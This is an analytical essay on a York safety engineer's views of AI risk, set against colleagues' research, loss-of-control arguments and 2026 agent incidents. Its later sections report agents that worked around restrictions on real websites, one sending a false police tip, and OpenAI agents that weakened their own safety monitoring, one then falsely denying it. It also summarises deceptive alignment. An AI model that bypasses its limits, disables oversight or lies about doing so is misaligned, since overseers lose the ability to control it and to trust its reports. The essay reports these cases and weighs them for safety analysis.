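When the University of York asked for her thoughts on the future of AI in October 2024, she said she had seen AI and robots up close and was excited about their potential for "specific and targeted applications". She was not concerned that they would "run away by themselves". She called them tools, though advanced ones, and said the people who develop and use them are responsible for them and can make good or bad decisions.

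Her answer combines a view about who is responsible for AI with a prediction that AI will stay under control. If a hospital uses the infusion pump on a children's ward, where nobody has made a safety case for it, the fault lies with the hospital and perhaps the manufacturer. Few safety engineers would disagree. The view is also useful because it leads investigators to find out who chose the pump and who set its limits. But the prediction doesn't follow from it, because an organisation can be responsible for a system and still lose control of it.

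It is unclear what she meant by "by themselves". She may have meant only that machines will not develop wishes of their own and turn on people, as they do in films. Or she may have meant that AI systems will stay within the limits people set, which is much harder to defend. Since she had just mentioned targeted applications, she was probably thinking of systems like those York studies, such as a ship's navigation software, rather than a general-purpose agent with internet access.

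### Nearer harms

She was more careful in May 2025, when she told the University of York that it is "good to keep an eye on" long-term risks, but that her group had kept working on "more immediate, tangible and likely" ones. By these she meant harm from autonomous software, especially software that uses machine learning.

Which risks deserve the most work depends on their severity as well as their likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, or nearly seven years of deaths on the world's roads. Anyone can count road deaths, but nobody knows whether the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, one in ten or one in a million. A centre with a few dozen researchers may also do more good where its methods already work. MacIntosh did not make this argument in full, but she said that safety "remains our specialism".

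In the same interview, she said that when she came to York in 2018, most people were not thinking about the safety of robotics and AI. She described what followed as "a frenzy", in which many countries set up AI safety institutes, some of which had since closed, and people often talked about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. After that, she said, several governments turned to national security and the public debate died down.

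Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, credits Britain with a leading role in the field and then describes a sharp turn in its policy. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was answering questions from senior MPs, one of whom, Liam Byrne, asked about companies that use AI to improve AI. Byrne published a transcript that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In it, Burnham quotes a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. Its staff told him that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence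 this is speeding up development, and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain". A few days later, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead work with the United States and China on preventing loss of control.

MacIntosh's history was a fair summary in spring 2025, but the debate she described as fading is now a top issue in British politics again.

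### Policy

In the 2024 interview she said she wanted to support policy change on safe AI and find ways for York's research to make a difference. To her, this means communicating new research in an accessible and engaging way and "finding the right audiences". It is also part of her job at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, whose *Influencing the policy around Safe AI and autonomous systems* mentions parliamentary reviews, government white papers and workshops for regulators.

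She has not said publicly which laws or rules she would like to change. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme was more specific in 2023, when she was leading its delivery. Before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, its *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK* advised policymakers to require safety cases, to help the public trust AI and give companies a clear path to using it safely. It also recommended training for industry, regulators and policymakers, and drawing on Britain's existing safety experts so that engineers build safety in from the start.

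The advice is sensible but also convenient for York, which writes guidance on safety cases, employs safety experts and runs training. The advice assumes that companies will keep building AI and need to show that each use is safe, so it offers little to someone who thinks certain systems are too dangerous to build. The summary is unsigned, so it is evidence of the programme's position rather than MacIntosh's.

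### Her colleagues' views

Ibrahim Habli, who directs research at the CfAA, has gone furthest in defining "AI safety". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk is technically the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but he argues that whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, so the people it affects, or representatives they trust, should have a say.

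He uses "harm" mainly to mean physical and psychological damage. He also regards discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy as serious, whether or not they count as safety problems, and wants engineers to consider them where relevant. He calls harm a safety incident if nobody intended it and a security event if somebody caused it maliciously. The British government defines AI safety more broadly. According to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), ministers have used the term for preventing and reducing both accidental and malicious harms. Rough adds that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, and cites a paper from Lloyd's Register Foundation, York's funder.

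Habli's account helps to explain why York prefers specific applications. If a car's software might misread a "slow down" sign in fog, engineers can estimate how often the car will drive in fog, how often the software will misread the sign and how bad the resulting crash might be. A general-purpose model has no such specific setting, and Habli says that developers often deliberately avoid giving it one. A company that later builds a product on the model usually can't see enough of the model or its training data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

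Habli ends by criticising both sides of the public debate, one for "deliberate downplaying of real and pressing safety concerns" and the other for "an unhealthy fixation on existential threats". His criticism is much sharper than MacIntosh's remark that long-term risks are worth watching, though he also accepts that uncontrolled use of powerful models could have catastrophic consequences. He thanks MacIntosh, among others, for feedback on the paper, so she had read it, but she may not have agreed with it.

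Habli has since worked on the more extreme risks himself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that researchers have proposed for the most capable AI models. The two hazards in its own worked example are deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while pursuing some other aim, and a model that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

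They mainly object that the proposed safety cases start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, find nothing alarming and argue that it is safe to release. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. An AI safety case would likewise need evidence about how developers chose and changed the training, as well as how the finished model behaved. This evidence matters especially for deceptive alignment, because a model that behaves well only during testing would pass the tests.

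Feakins and colleagues also suggest that a more capable system has more need of a safe organisation around it. They disagree with Hilton and colleagues, who imply that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture are relevant only to less capable systems. MacIntosh's emphasis on people making good or bad decisions fits well with Feakins and colleagues' view, even though she said in 2024 that she was not worried about AI running away.

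Rob Alexander, another York academic, has the view of responsibility closest to hers. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) says that anyone who uses generative AI (systems that produce text, images or software) must foresee the harm it might do, reduce that harm and keep checking. He is less reassuring about the technology. He says that no one understands it as fully as engineers understood earlier computer systems, and that using it to control medical treatment or a car directly could be "extremely dangerous". He also thinks it "foolish or dishonest" to talk in certainties about AI at present.

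### The case for worrying about loss of control

Some researchers think AI could well escape human control, which could end humanity. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he said that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Mattila is sceptical of doomsday scenarios.

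Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also warned for years about loss of control over AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He led the international scientific report on advanced AI for the 2024 summit in Seoul, and the University of York lists McDermid as a senior adviser on it.

In the usual argument for this worry, developers train a system to complete tasks and also set limits on what it may do. When a limit blocks a task, the system can finish the task by getting around the limit, and training can reward this unless somebody notices. As systems improve, they find more ways around their limits, and people find it harder to notice. The argument doesn't require the system to have wishes. It applies to any agent that plans its own steps, even one described as a tool, because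 such an agent, unlike a hammer, can choose how to complete its task.

The argument is weakest in the step from there to extinction. Krueger's "more likely than not" is a judgement about systems that don't yet exist, with no past cases to check it against. An engineer could accept everything in the previous paragraph and still think people will catch and repair most failures, as they have with aircraft.

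### Agents that worked around their limits

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, gave both sides examples to cite. Early that month, IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) covered OpenAI tests in which models bypassed safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July one version had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but nobody detected and reported what had happened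 for two months.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Four days later the company described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

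These cases support much of what MacIntosh said in 2025. They involved autonomous software built on machine learning, and the harm was real and immediate, though mostly small. People had also made the decisions that allowed the harm, such as giving Claude live internet access during tests. Anthropic suspended that access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents. The false tip was a safety incident under Habli's definitions because nobody intended it.

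They are harder to reconcile with her 2024 remark, because nobody told Claude to get around the restrictions. AI systems had "run away by themselves", briefly and on a small scale, if that means acting outside set limits without a human decision to do so. They had not if it means escaping for good, and Anthropic could still cut off the access. Krueger's forecast requires systems that people can no longer stop, which these were not.

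OpenAI's monitoring cases should worry a safety engineer most. The limiter on the infusion pump works because the dosing software can't reach it. An agent that can change files and settings on a company's computers may be able to reach its own limiter, in which case engineers can't count the limiter as a separate safeguard in a safety case. They can try to restore the separation, for instance by running the monitor on machines the agent can't touch, but they would need evidence that the separation holds against a system that is good at finding ways through.

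MacIntosh gave her two interviews 24 and 17 months before these reports, so she could not have taken them into account. She does not seem to have commented on AI risk in public since, so it is unknown whether she is still unconcerned about AI running away. Her undated statement on the Institute for Safe Autonomy's home page is about the institute's academics and how they work together. McDermid more often speaks for the CfAA on AI risk. McDermid (2024), in *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, discussed the low marks that six leading AI developers had received for safety, and two months later McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, wrote about the Paris summit. McDermid also responded when the Prime Minister talked about global standards for AI in September 2026, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *News and events*.
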